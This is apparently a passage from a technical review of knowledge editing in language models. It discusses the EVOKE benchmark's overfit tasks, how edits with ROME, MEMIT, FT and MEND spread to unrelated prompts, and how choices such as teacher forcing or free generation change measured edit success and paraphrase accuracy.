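Zhang and colleagues built EVOKE for this purpose from three existing datasets. The edits, rephrasings and neighbouring subjects come from CounterFact, the two-step questions from CounterFactPlus (by Yao and colleagues), and the questions on other facts about the edited subject from RippleEdits-Popular. All 1,489 edits introduce false facts. Two of the six tasks test recall of the new answer. The other four, called overfit tasks, use questions whose correct answers are unrelated to that answer.

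| Task | Prompts | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (recall) | 1,489 | "Spike Hughes originates from" | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase (recall) | 2,062 | "Spike Hughes is native to" | Philadelphia |
| Subject specificity | 458 | "The profession of Spike Hughes is" | musician |
| Relation specificity | 10,310 | "Max Mosley originates from" | London |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 822 | "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?" | cheesesteaks |
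| Prefix distraction | 10,310 | "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from" | London |

Subject specificity questions keep the subject of the edit and change the relation, while relation specificity questions keep the relation and change the subject. Prefix distraction puts the new fact in front of a relation specificity question. CounterFactPlus didn't include the old answers to its two-step questions, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write them and checked that the unedited GPT-J could recall them. They also had GPT-4o reword questions that revealed what kind of answer was expected.

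These tests only work if the new answer would clearly be wrong, as "Philadelphia" would be for someone's profession. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits a model to say that the basketball player Luka Doncic plays for the Lakers instead of the Mavericks, then asks "Who does Luka Doncic play with?" It counts "Lakers" as overfitting because the expected answer is a teammate's name, but many people would accept "the Lakers".

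The subject questions probably belong to different edits from the other questions. Ye and colleagues mention a main split of 1,031 edits, which is half the number of rephrasings and a tenth of the number of relation questions. That leaves 458 edits, exactly the number of subject questions. However, the published example shows all six tasks for one edit. If the subject questions do belong to different edits, comparing subject errors with relation errors means comparing two groups of edits.

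### Scores that run in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues record the average probability of three answers to each kind of question: the new answer $o^*$ (Direct Probability), the correct answer $c$ (Correct Answer Probability) and, for two-step questions, the answer that was correct before the edit (Original Answer Probability). They also compare answers in pairs. Over $N$ questions $q_i$ with correct answers $c_i$,

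$$\text{Editing Overfit Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[P(c_i\mid q_i)>P(o_i^*\mid q_i)\right].$$

The Answer Modify Score has the same form but compares the correct answer with the old one. On the two recall tasks, the correct answer is $o^*$, so the score measures edit success and paraphrase accuracy.

Despite its name, a higher Editing Overfit Score means less overfitting. Parts of the paper describe it the other way round, as the share of cases in which the model favours the new answer, but the results follow the formula. On two-step questions, the unedited GPT-J scores 94.16 percent, and the same model scores 34.91 percent after a ROME edit. Subtracting the score from 100 gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the share of questions on which the new answer beats the correct one. Ye and colleagues report that share directly and call it the overfit rate.

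A model with an overfit rate of 60 percent may write the new answer less than 60 percent of the time, because a third answer may be more probable than both the new answer and the correct one. Before any edit, GPT-J already gives the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 15.72 percent of relation questions and 35.19 percent of prefix-distraction prompts, so an edit is responsible only for the increase above those rates.

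### Right and wrong answers rise together

The two-step questions gave Zhang and colleagues their first sign of the problem. These are their results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Two-step questions | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the new answer | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 5.20 | 17.96 | 18.49 |
| Probability of the old answer | 12.61 | 3.65 | 5.82 |
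| Overfit rate | 5.84 | 65.09 | 49.51 |

In the example, the edited model gives "Philadelphia" a high probability when asked for a famous food. But the correct answer also became more than three times as probable as before the edit, and the old answer lost most of its probability. The edited model therefore makes some use of the new fact, though it also produces the new answer where it does not belong.

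Zhang and colleagues argue that the inflated probability of the new answer crowds out the correct one. On these questions, that can explain only part of the correct answer's low probability. Their own modification of ROME lowered the new answer's probability from 41.03 to 11.12 percent, but the correct answer's probability stayed almost the same, at 17.17 percent, and the freed probability went to other answers.

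FT gave the new answer a probability of 42.51 percent, about the same as ROME did, but raised the probability of the correct answer only to 8.91 percent. One edit in the paper moves Bhamdoun, a town in Lebanon, to Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located, GPT-J edited with FT only repeated "Portugal". With FT-L or MEND, it produced neither "Portugal" nor the correct answer, "Lisbon".

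### The subject or the relation as the trigger

The methods differ most in which questions wrongly produce the new answer. On relation questions such as "Max Mosley originates from", FT raised the new answer's average probability in GPT-J from 0.31 to 56.46 percent, while ROME raised it only to 2.51 percent. On subject questions, which ask for another fact about the edited subject, ROME raised it from 0.63 to 54.15 percent. The table gives the overfit rates for subject questions and then relation questions.

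| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.41 / 20.39 | 19.65 / 15.72 | 2.62 / 17.08 |
| FT | 48.69 / 59.19 | unreliable / 90.26 | 53.93 / 81.17 |
| FT-L | 22.93 / 29.88 | 22.93 / 19.76 | 4.80 / 18.92 |
| MEND | 63.97 / 55.35 | 66.16 / 46.91 | not reported |
| ROME | 78.17 / 22.77 | 93.23 / 20.36 | 54.37 / 18.89 |
| MEMIT | 74.02 / 22.19 | 82.31 / 17.86 | 76.64 / 21.92 |

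ROME and MEMIT attach the new answer mainly to the subject. Their relation rates stay within five points of the unedited model's, while their subject rates are far higher. FT and MEND attach it to both the subject and the relation. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, FT attaches it more to the relation, so the edited model is more likely to answer "Philadelphia" when asked the same question about Max Mosley than when asked for the edited subject's profession.

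The published table has a figure for the missing cell, but it is probably a misprint. For FT on GPT-J's subject questions, the table gives the new answer an average probability of 37.5 percent and the correct answer 0.38 percent, with an Editing Overfit Score of 61.5. The first and last figures have one decimal place, while nearly all the others have two. A score of 61.5 is also impossible with 458 questions, since 281 of them make 61.4 percent and 282 make 61.6. And if the correct answer were more probable than the new one on 61.5 percent of the questions, despite averaging only 0.38 percent, the new answer would need to average about 96 percent on the rest. Zhang and colleagues also write that fine-tuning has similarly high overfitting on both kinds of question, which a score of 61.5 would contradict.

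ROME's formula explains its pattern. ROME treats an MLP's down-projection $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key, where the key is the list of activations at the last token of the subject. Let $k_*$ be the key for Spike Hughes and $v_*$ the value that makes the model answer "Philadelphia". Let $C$ be a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which activations tend to occur together. ROME's weight change alters the output for another key $k'$ by

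$$\Delta W\,k' = (v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 when $k'=k_*$. It replaces the similarity in the overlap calculation for gradient edits, except that $C^{-1}$ discounts whatever the two keys share with ordinary text. ROME computes $k_*$ by averaging the subject's key over several random texts placed before the name. "The profession of" acts as another such text, so the key for "Spike Hughes" in that prompt is close to $k_*$ and receives nearly the full correction. The words that state the relation come after the name in the edit prompt, so they can't affect the key. Max Mosley has a different key, so the prompt about him receives little of the correction.

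FT's gradient sums over every token in the edit prompt without favoring the subject. These tokens include the final "from", where the model has to produce its answer. The prompt "Max Mosley originates from" ends with the same two words, so a correction that acts at "from" will carry over to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest more generally that FT and MEND learn to map the whole prompt to the answer.

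The number of parameters changed can't explain any of this on the GPT models. FT and ROME each change one MLP matrix of the same size in GPT-J, but their overfit rates on relation questions are 70 points apart. The two methods differ in which layer they change, which tokens the update acts on and how they compute the update.

### When the prompt repeats the edit

Unedited models already have higher overfit rates on prefix distraction than on the other three overfit tasks. Language models often repeat names from earlier in a text, so even without an edit, putting the sentence "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia" before a prompt about Max Mosley makes "Philadelphia" a more likely continuation. In the unedited GPT-J, adding such a sentence raises the overfit rate from 15.72 to 35.19 percent.

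After a ROME edit, the same sentence has a much larger effect, raising the overfit rate from 20.36 to 67.43 percent. This is because the added sentence contains Hughes's name, which triggers the edit, while a relation question on its own does not. FT gave the new answer an average probability of 77.43 percent on these prompts, but its overfit rate was already 90.26 percent without the added sentence and rose only to 95.42 percent with it.

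Results on this task can look more severe than they are without the unedited model's baseline. Llama-2-7B already prefers the false answer on 41.56 percent of the prompts before editing, so ROME's 53.34 percent is an increase of only about 12 points.

### The same test on newer models

Ye and colleagues later reran the benchmark on recent, much stronger chat models. Three of the researchers had also worked on EVOKE, so this is not an independent check. The team made one edit at a time, so later edits could not overwrite earlier ones. The first column of results gives paraphrase accuracy, and the others give overfit rates.

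| Model and method | Rephrasings | Same subject | Same relation | Prefix | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 8.49 | 2.18 | 10.44 | 30.91 | 6.33 |
| FT | 98.69 | 88.21 | 92.22 | 95.95 | 71.29 |
| MEND | 77.55 | 25.98 | 60.12 | 80.86 | 45.26 |
| ROME | 99.22 | 57.42 | 15.50 | 45.16 | 32.60 |
| MEMIT | 99.42 | 72.93 | 18.28 | 72.25 | 43.43 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 15.86 | 2.40 | 16.16 | 29.94 | 14.23 |
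| FT | 99.37 | 99.78 | 98.40 | 97.61 | 94.53 |
| MEND | 67.46 | 24.02 | 50.03 | 67.13 | 37.96 |
| ROME | 95.10 | 50.87 | 19.39 | 37.04 | 40.51 |
| MEMIT | 95.78 | 70.31 | 21.15 | 52.67 | 45.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unedited | 12.95 | 6.33 | 13.79 | 35.70 | 5.47 |
| FT | 98.21 | 91.70 | 93.11 | 97.25 | 66.91 |
| MEND | 90.20 | 51.31 | 84.36 | 91.65 | 57.54 |
| ROME | 98.64 | 67.25 | 18.35 | 42.95 | 30.17 |
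| MEMIT | 99.18 | 75.33 | 18.60 | 45.70 | 28.59 |

The overfit rates of ROME and MEMIT are again close to those of the unedited models on relation questions and far above them on subject questions. FT again combines near-perfect paraphrase accuracy with very high overfit rates, but these are no longer clearly higher on relation questions than on subject questions. On Mistral-7B, the new answer beat the correct one on 457 of the 458 subject questions.

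The rephrasings and the relation questions can be compared directly because both use the same two answers. "Philadelphia" should score higher than "London" when the question is about Hughes, and lower when it is about Mosley. If an edit is specific to Hughes, there should be a wide gap between the two columns. With FT the gap is 6.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1 on Qwen3.5-9B and 1.0 on Mistral-7B. With ROME and MEMIT it is at least 74 points on all three models. On Mistral-7B, FT would rank above both ROME and MEMIT if only the paraphrase column were used.

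A wide gap still doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact, because the subject-triggered errors of ROME and MEMIT don't affect it. But the gap is a useful correction to paraphrase accuracy when an edit may have spread. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues' earlier results for the cap in FT-L are mixed. On GPT-J, FT-L scored 52 points lower than FT on rephrasings, but its gap was wider, at 25.7 points against 7.5. On GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, FT had the wider gap. Zhang and colleagues treat FT-L's low overfitting as a sign of failed edits. That is fair for Llama-2-7B, where FT-L's gap was only 2.6 points. It is too harsh for GPT-J, where FT-L's smaller update affected fewer prompts but distinguished better between subjects.

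Like fine-tuning, MEND can score well on rephrasings in this way. When Ye and colleagues also edited Qwen1.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, MEND reached 99.47 percent on rephrasings, with overfit rates of 97.60 percent on subject questions and 98.33 percent on relation questions. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, MEND had lower overfit rates but also much lower accuracy on rephrasings.

All these figures compare the probabilities of fixed answers to plain-text prompts. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT did noticeably better on the two-step questions when Ye and colleagues asked the questions in an ordinary chat format.

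### Does tying the prompt to the answer explain it?

Zhang and colleagues blame the training objective that the methods share. FT, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all change the model to make the new answer likely after the edit prompt, using very few examples. In the researchers' view, the easiest way to do this is to tie the words of the prompt directly to the answer, so that the model responds to "Microsoft" and "founded by" with "Steve Jobs" whatever the question. An unedited model recalls a fact in two stages. Its early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's last token, and later layers select the part relevant to the question. An edit that ties the prompt to the answer bypasses the second stage.

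Zhang and colleagues' experiments with MEMIT give this some support. They increased the number of simultaneous edits from one to 1,000 and found only marginal differences, with slightly worse results on rephrasings and most of the overfit tasks. Inserting many facts at once should have helped if the problem were an ordinary shortage of examples, but they point out that the extra facts are unrelated, so each fact still has hardly any examples of its own. Training on rephrasings of the edit improved results on rephrased questions but worsened them on the other tasks, while training on other facts about the subject improved all four overfit tasks.

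But an objective shared by all four methods can't explain why they fail on different questions. If the loss alone determined the failures, ROME would place Max Mosley in Philadelphia as often as FT does. Ye and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that many models fit the same edit and the design of the method favours some of them over others. MEMIT adjusts what the model retrieves at the subject's last token. This adjustment fits the intended rule of updating one relation of the subject, but it fits equally well a cruder rule of giving the new answer whenever the subject appears. The overfit rates suggest that MEMIT usually installs the cruder rule.

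Ye and colleagues reduced MEMIT's overfit rates on all four tasks by lowering the learning rate of its vector search, without changing the objective. The objective allows an edit to tie the prompt to the answer and does not discourage it, but how far this happens therefore also depends on the method and the size of the update.

### A new answer that becomes likely everywhere

Training may also make the new answer more likely in general, even on prompts unrelated to the edit. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes this effect, which it calls priming, in models fine-tuned on facts that conflict with what they had already learned. After fine-tuning on the statement that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago, a model also gave "79" for mammals' running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Mundane facts and randomly jumbled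 ones caused much less priming.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, studied priming on a larger scale in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, a place, a job or a food. One text claims that the feeling of joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. They trained a language model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training, and then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". For a keyword $w$ and test openings $z$, their priming score is

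$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w\mid z)}{P_{\text{before}}(w\mid z)}.$$

The trained model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The best predictor of this priming was the keyword's probability in its original text, measured before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little when it was higher. Sun and colleagues found the same relationship in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models.

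The overlap calculation gives a plausible reason. Training has to raise the logit of an unlikely answer further, and other prompts receive part of that increase. To reach a probability of 97 percent, an edit has to add about 5.7 logits if the answer starts at 10 percent and about 10.4 if it starts at 0.1 percent. A prompt with a similarity of 0.3 then gains 1.7 logits in the first case and 3.1 in the second. This only roughly matches the experiment by Sun and colleagues, who trained for a set number of batches and not to a fixed probability.

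Priming explains FT's errors on relation questions well, because "Philadelphia" is at least the right kind of answer to "Max Mosley originates from", just as vermilion is a colour. It explains the errors on subject questions less well. Sun and colleagues found that priming was much weaker when the opening belonged to a different theme, such as when a model trained on a colour had to name a country or a job. "The profession of Spike Hughes is" calls for a job, so priming alone should make "Philadelphia" only slightly more likely there. Yet FT's overfit rates on such questions were between 88 and 100 percent in the three larger models that Ye and colleagues tested. Priming explains ROME's errors even less well, because a general rise in the new answer's probability would also have affected questions about Max Mosley, where ROME has almost no effect.

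Sun and colleagues' result also suggests that the EVOKE figures may not hold outside the benchmark. Every edit in EVOKE replaces a true answer with a false one, to which the model usually assigns a low probability. Someone correcting a real error may be adding an answer that the model already rates as fairly likely, and that answer may then appear less often where it does not belong. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues break down overfit rates by the new answer's probability before the edit.

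### Forgetting the correct answer

The new answer can also appear where it does not belong because the correct one has become weaker. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the effect of learning new facts from that of fine-tuning in general. The researchers trained a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions about facts it didn't know. Accuracy on a held-out set of known facts peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed stable.

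The Editing Overfit Score can't separate this from the spread of the new answer, because either is enough to lower the score. The average probabilities in EVOKE give some indication of which is responsible. On GPT-J's relation questions, FT lowered the correct answer's probability from 9.43 to 3.01 percent while the new answer gained 56 points, so the new answer's rise is clearly the main cause. On Llama-2-7B's subject questions, however, the correct answer fell from 42.37 to 11.03 percent, a loss of 31 points, while the new answer gained only 9. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other answers. The new answer beat the correct one on 53.93 percent of these questions, and much of that rate probably reflects ordinary damage to what the model knew about the subject.

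## How the choice of test changes the result

Researchers measure edit success and paraphrase accuracy in several ways, and the same edited model can score 100 percent on one test and about 20 percent on another. The gap between edit success and paraphrase accuracy also changes with the test.

### Supplying the correct earlier tokens

Many tests of edited models use teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The tester gives the model both the question and the target answer, then checks at each position in the answer whether the model's most probable next token matches. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the predictions therefore don't depend on what the model would have written earlier. In free generation, the model gets only the question and continues from its own output.

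Suppose an edit is meant to make a model name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, but the model still ranks "Bill" as the most likely first word of its answer to "Who established Microsoft?" In free generation, it writes "Bill Gates" and fails. Under teacher forcing, it also gets the first token wrong, but the tester then supplies "Steve" and the model correctly predicts "Jobs". The usual score is the share of tokens that match, so this failed edit scores 50 percent. An unedited model might well have predicted "Jobs" after "Steve" too, so the second token is poor evidence that the edit worked.

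Teacher forcing can hide the fact that a model has memorised the wording of the edit prompts. Suppose a model gets both tokens of "Steve Jobs" right on every edit prompt. On rephrased prompts, it gets "Steve" right only 40 percent of the time, but always gets "Jobs" right when the tester supplies "Steve". Its edit success is 100 percent on both tests. Its paraphrase accuracy is 70 percent with teacher forcing, which averages over the two tokens, and 40 percent with free generation. The gap between edit success and paraphrase accuracy is therefore 30 points with teacher forcing and 60 with free generation.

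Part of the problem is that the test gives partial credit for matching only some of the tokens. If every token had to match, teacher forcing would give the same result as free generation cut off at the length of the wanted answer, provided the model always writes its most probable token. A model that predicts each token correctly after the correct earlier ones would have written those earlier tokens itself. Even this stricter test wouldn't show what the model writes after the answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, so the tester can supply only a few correct tokens, but even one is half of a two-token answer.

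### Edits that fail in ordinary use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these choices matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and a test called WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding). WILD puts a short instruction before the question, lets the edited model write until it stops on its own, and uses a second language model to judge the whole answer.

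Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5 percent of Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions in QAEdit, whereas earlier work had suggested they would correct 96.8 percent. The average includes GRACE and WISE, which store edits outside the model's original weights and scored 1.2 and 21.6 percent. The four methods that change the original weights averaged 52.0 percent, and FT-M did best with 61.1 percent.

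The new questions explain little of this drop, because edit success on the usual test is nearly the same for QAEdit as for the older datasets. The table shows edit success, then paraphrase accuracy, averaged over three models, for all methods together and for FT-M alone.

| Dataset | All methods, usual test | All methods, WILD | FT-M, usual test | FT-M, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 / 79.2 | 43.8 / 40.0 | 100.0 / 92.3 | 57.0 / 50.9 |
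| CounterFact | 96.5 / 40.5 | 55.7 / 28.3 | 100.0 / 47.4 | 83.9 / 42.0 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 / 77.9 | 38.9 / 35.1 | 100.0 / 93.9 | 57.8 / 54.6 |

Both scores are lower under WILD, and the average gap between them narrows from 16.4 points to 3.8 on zsRE and from 56.0 to 27.4 on CounterFact, although the Microsoft example would suggest a wider gap. One reason for the narrowing is that WILD puts an instruction before the edit prompt, so even its measure of edit success doesn't use the exact text on which the edit was trained. An edit that depends on that text can fail on both measures, so the narrower gap is not evidence that the edits generalise better. For FT-M on CounterFact, the gap is still 42 points under WILD.

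Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test one at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it and gives the resulting edit success.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Free generation, cut to the answer's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
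| Language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model has to stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Scores fall by 8 to 14 points when the model generates freely, and by another 17 to 23 when it must also stop by itself. In this experiment, revealing the answer's length therefore inflated the scores more than supplying the tokens did. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw in the usual test, but they count revealing the length as part of teacher forcing.

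The effect of the test is clearest for FT-M when there is no instruction before the question. FT-M scores 100 percent in free generation if the tester cuts the output to the right length, but 20.2 percent if the model has to stop by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then wrote the name twice more. The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as wrong. Failing to stop is a real fault in a deployed model, but it doesn't mean the model failed to learn the fact.

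The fault also seems easy to reduce. FT-M's loss covers the tokens of the answer, so training doesn't teach the model to stop unless the answer ends with a marker for the end of the text. Yang and colleagues added this marker to the training answers for every method in their later study of fine-tuning. FT-M then reached 75.3 percent edit success under WILD after 1,000 sequential zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the earlier study, FT-M scored 1.3 percent after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, although the same edited model scored 87.9 percent on the usual test. The two studies used different versions of the model, so the marker may not account for the whole difference.

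Teacher forcing can't explain the main results against the claim about parameters, because the models received no part of the answer during testing. De Cao and colleagues' fact-checking model only chose between true and false, and their question-answering model generated its own answers. Yang and colleagues used WILD to compare training one location with training all the weights. In both studies, the broader edits had higher paraphrase accuracy.

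### When free generation gives the higher score

Teacher forcing doesn't always give the higher score. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* reports both kinds of test for AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT designed to keep weight changes from disturbing facts the model should preserve. The researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one fact after another and tested it after the last edit. One dataset was MQuAKE, whose edit prompts are sentences to complete and whose rephrasings are questions.

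| Dataset | Test | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE | teacher forcing | 91.2 | 49.7 | 41.5 |
| MQuAKE | free generation | 60.4 | 51.4 | 9.0 |
| zsRE | teacher forcing | 88.2 | 82.0 | 6.2 |
| zsRE | free generation | 53.8 | 45.1 | 8.7 |

Compared with teacher forcing, free generation slightly widens the gap on zsRE but narrows it on MQuAKE, where paraphrase accuracy rises a little. String matching, which the paper uses to score freely generated answers, may be responsible. If the match can occur anywhere in the reply, "He comes from Philadelphia" counts as correct, whereas teacher forcing requires "Philadelphia" to come first.

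Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked string matches by hand and found that the method tends to accept wrong answers. Requiring the whole reply to equal the reference answer instead rejects correct answers that use synonyms or different formatting, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* points out.

### Beating the old answer

Under CounterFact's original scoring and EVOKE's, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit about Spike Hughes replaces "London" with "Philadelphia", and after a rephrased prompt the edited model gives "Philadelphia" a probability of 5 percent, "London" 2 percent and "Manchester" 30 percent. The edit passes, although the model would write "Manchester". This test is easier than one that requires the new answer to be the model's most probable, since any edit that passes the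 stricter test also passes this one.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, four unedited models already preferred the false new answer on 6 to 24 percent of edit prompts and 8 to 27 percent of rephrasings. A test that checks for this preference would therefore count some edits as successful before they were made.

The choice of test can also affect whether a method appears to memorise wording. When Ye and colleagues applied ROME to Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 100 percent of edit prompts and 99.22 percent of rephrasings. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, a refined version of ROME on Llama-3-8B scored 99.9 percent on CounterFact's edit prompts but 42.2 percent on its rephrasings, measured by matching tokens. The first result suggests almost no memorisation of wording and the second suggests a great deal, though the scoring may not explain the whole difference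 because the models and prompts also differ slightly.

A low score on the easier test is more informative than a high one. FT-L on GPT-J made the new answer more probable than the old on fewer than half of EVOKE's rephrasings, and a stricter test could only lower that figure. FT-L's near-perfect edit success is less certain, because some of those edits might also fail a stricter test on the edit prompt itself. Those would be weak edits rather than cases of wording memorisation.

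### What counts as a rephrasing

The methods that De Cao and colleagues tested scored between 1 and 7 points higher on human rephrasings than on back-translated ones. The back-translated questions also exaggerated the benefit of editing all layers instead of one. Without a cap, the all-layer edit led by 7.9 points on the back-translated questions and by 5.3 on the human ones.

Differences between datasets can be far larger. The best example is LocFT-BF, Yang and colleagues' single-location method. They tested it under WILD after 3,000 edits from each dataset, using their own training code. The table gives edit success, then paraphrase accuracy.

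| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.97 / 75.83 | 99.73 / 33.23 | 98.87 / 73.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.93 / 49.57 | 99.67 / 39.53 | 98.90 / 74.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.87 / 74.37 | 99.73 / 11.77 | 99.43 / 53.30 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, edit success is almost the same on zsRE and CounterFact, but paraphrase accuracy is 62.6 points lower on CounterFact. Mistral-7B has the lowest paraphrase accuracy of the models on zsRE but the highest on the other two datasets.

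CounterFact's rephrasings here put unrelated text before an unchanged prompt. For "What sport does Dave Winfield play? They play", the added text is another person's name and a stray list number. This text changes the activations at every later token, which can prevent an edit from carrying over. The edit still depends on the training text, but on what comes before the question rather than how the question is phrased. EVOKE also takes its rephrasings from CounterFact, but its published example, "Spike Hughes is native to", changes the verb and adds nothing in front. A score on "CounterFact rephrasings" can therefore refer to either kind of change.

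The choice of test also affects which method looks best. On Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF beat MEMIT on zsRE's rephrasings by 74.37 percent to 32.10, but on CounterFact MEMIT led by 40.90 to 11.77. Yang and colleagues attribute MEMIT's lead on CounterFact to its search, which uses random text before the prompt and so trains on the kind of variation that CounterFact tests. This fits their finding that LocFT-BF improves sharply on CounterFact when its training prompts include such text.

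Testing whether an edit will work in a chatbot requires both kinds of rephrasing, because users choose their own words and other text usually comes before their question. Averaging the two scores would hide which kind causes the failures.

### Two-step questions in a chat

Ye and colleagues tested edited chat models by simply asking them questions. They entered each of EVOKE's two-step questions, such as the one about the famous food of Spike Hughes's city, as a user message in the model's normal chat format, without asking the model to reason step by step.

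Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for factuality and for fluency, and the researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 100. The factuality score measures how well a reply reasons from the new fact, even though that fact is false. A reply that clearly uses the new fact and draws the right conclusion gets 5, and one that reverts to the old fact gets 0. Fluency measures whether the text is natural and free of repetition. The table lists factuality first, then fluency.

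| Model | Unedited | FT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 / 90.4 | 33.0 / 89.0 | 49.6 / 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 / 97.4 | 17.8 / 63.8 | 55.0 / 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 / 98.6 | 16.6 / 21.4 | 64.6 / 90.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 / 98.4 | 49.6 / 70.8 | 65.8 / 90.2 |

ROME's factuality is higher than FT's on every model. On the three larger models, the two methods scored within 5 points of each other on rephrasings, but their factuality scores differ by 16 to 48 points. High paraphrase accuracy, at least on EVOKE's easier test, is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can reason with an edit. On Mistral-7B, FT's fluency of 21.4 suggests that the edit damaged the model's writing in general, which may account for much of FT's low factuality there. That explanation doesn't apply to Qwen1.5-0.5B, where FT's replies were fluent but usually didn't use the new fact properly.

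Ye and colleagues argue that more capable models reason better with their edits. ROME's and MEMIT's scores rise from the weakest model to the strongest, but FT's fall from 33.0 to 17.8 and 16.6 before rising to 49.6. Four models provide at most weak evidence of a pattern.

The scores cluster at the two extremes, which the average does not show. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7 percent of replies received the full 5 points and 24.2 percent received none. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the model either completes the whole chain of reasoning or makes no use of the new fact. However, the scoring rules contribute to the split because they give 0 to any reply that returns to the old fact. One model edited with MEMIT began its reply with the new fact, then took it back and answered from the old one. The reply scored 0 even though the model had some access to the edit.

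To check the judge, human raters scored 100 replies by the same rules. Their average for factuality was 3.17 out of 5, compared with the judge's 3.21, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. For fluency, the averages were 4.39 and 4.34, with a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that the judge applied the rules as people would, though it can't show that the rules are the right ones.

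The replies also suggest that a chat helps because the model can write out the intermediate steps. The ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B worked through the steps in order in 81.3 percent of its correct answers. Once the model has written that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, it only has to name a food from Philadelphia, which it could do before the edit. EVOKE's plain-text test compares the probabilities of fixed answers straight after the question, so the model can't write the intermediate step first. The two tests also score different things, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the chat format.

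To write that intermediate step, the model has to produce the new answer after text that differs from the edit prompt. A correct chain of reasoning is therefore some evidence that the edit works beyond its trained wording. But the model generates its own wording for the step, which may be close to that of the edit prompt. Ye and colleagues didn't put EVOKE's rephrasings into the chat format or have the model write out answers to them. A model that reasons well from "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia" in a chat could still answer "London" when a user asks where Hughes grew up.

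## Which remedies improve paraphrase accuracy, and at what cost

Training the edit on more than one sentence is the most direct way to make an edited model answer "Philadelphia" when a user asks where Spike Hughes grew up. Weight caps, learning rates and early stopping mainly change how strongly an edit acts. Extra training sentences can also change which prompts it affects, because each one adds its own activations to the weight change and so gives another sentence that a later question might resemble. Other remedies keep the single sentence and change either the editor or the training objective.

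### Random text in front of the prompt

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, added two kinds of sentence to the ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J. The first kind, which they call paraphrases, keeps the edit prompt unchanged and puts a few random words written by the unedited model in front of it, as in "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The second kind states facts about unrelated subjects. With 15 prefixed copies and 20 unrelated facts per edit, 10,000 edits became 360,000 training sentences. The loss covered only the answer tokens, as in FT-M.

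The table gives edit success, paraphrase accuracy and locality after all 10,000 edits.

| Training text | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 |
| Edits only | 97.1 / 62.1 / 34.7 | 97.6 / 91.7 / 32.9 |
| Edits and prefixed copies | 100.0 / 92.5 / 38.0 | 99.9 / 98.7 / 29.9 |
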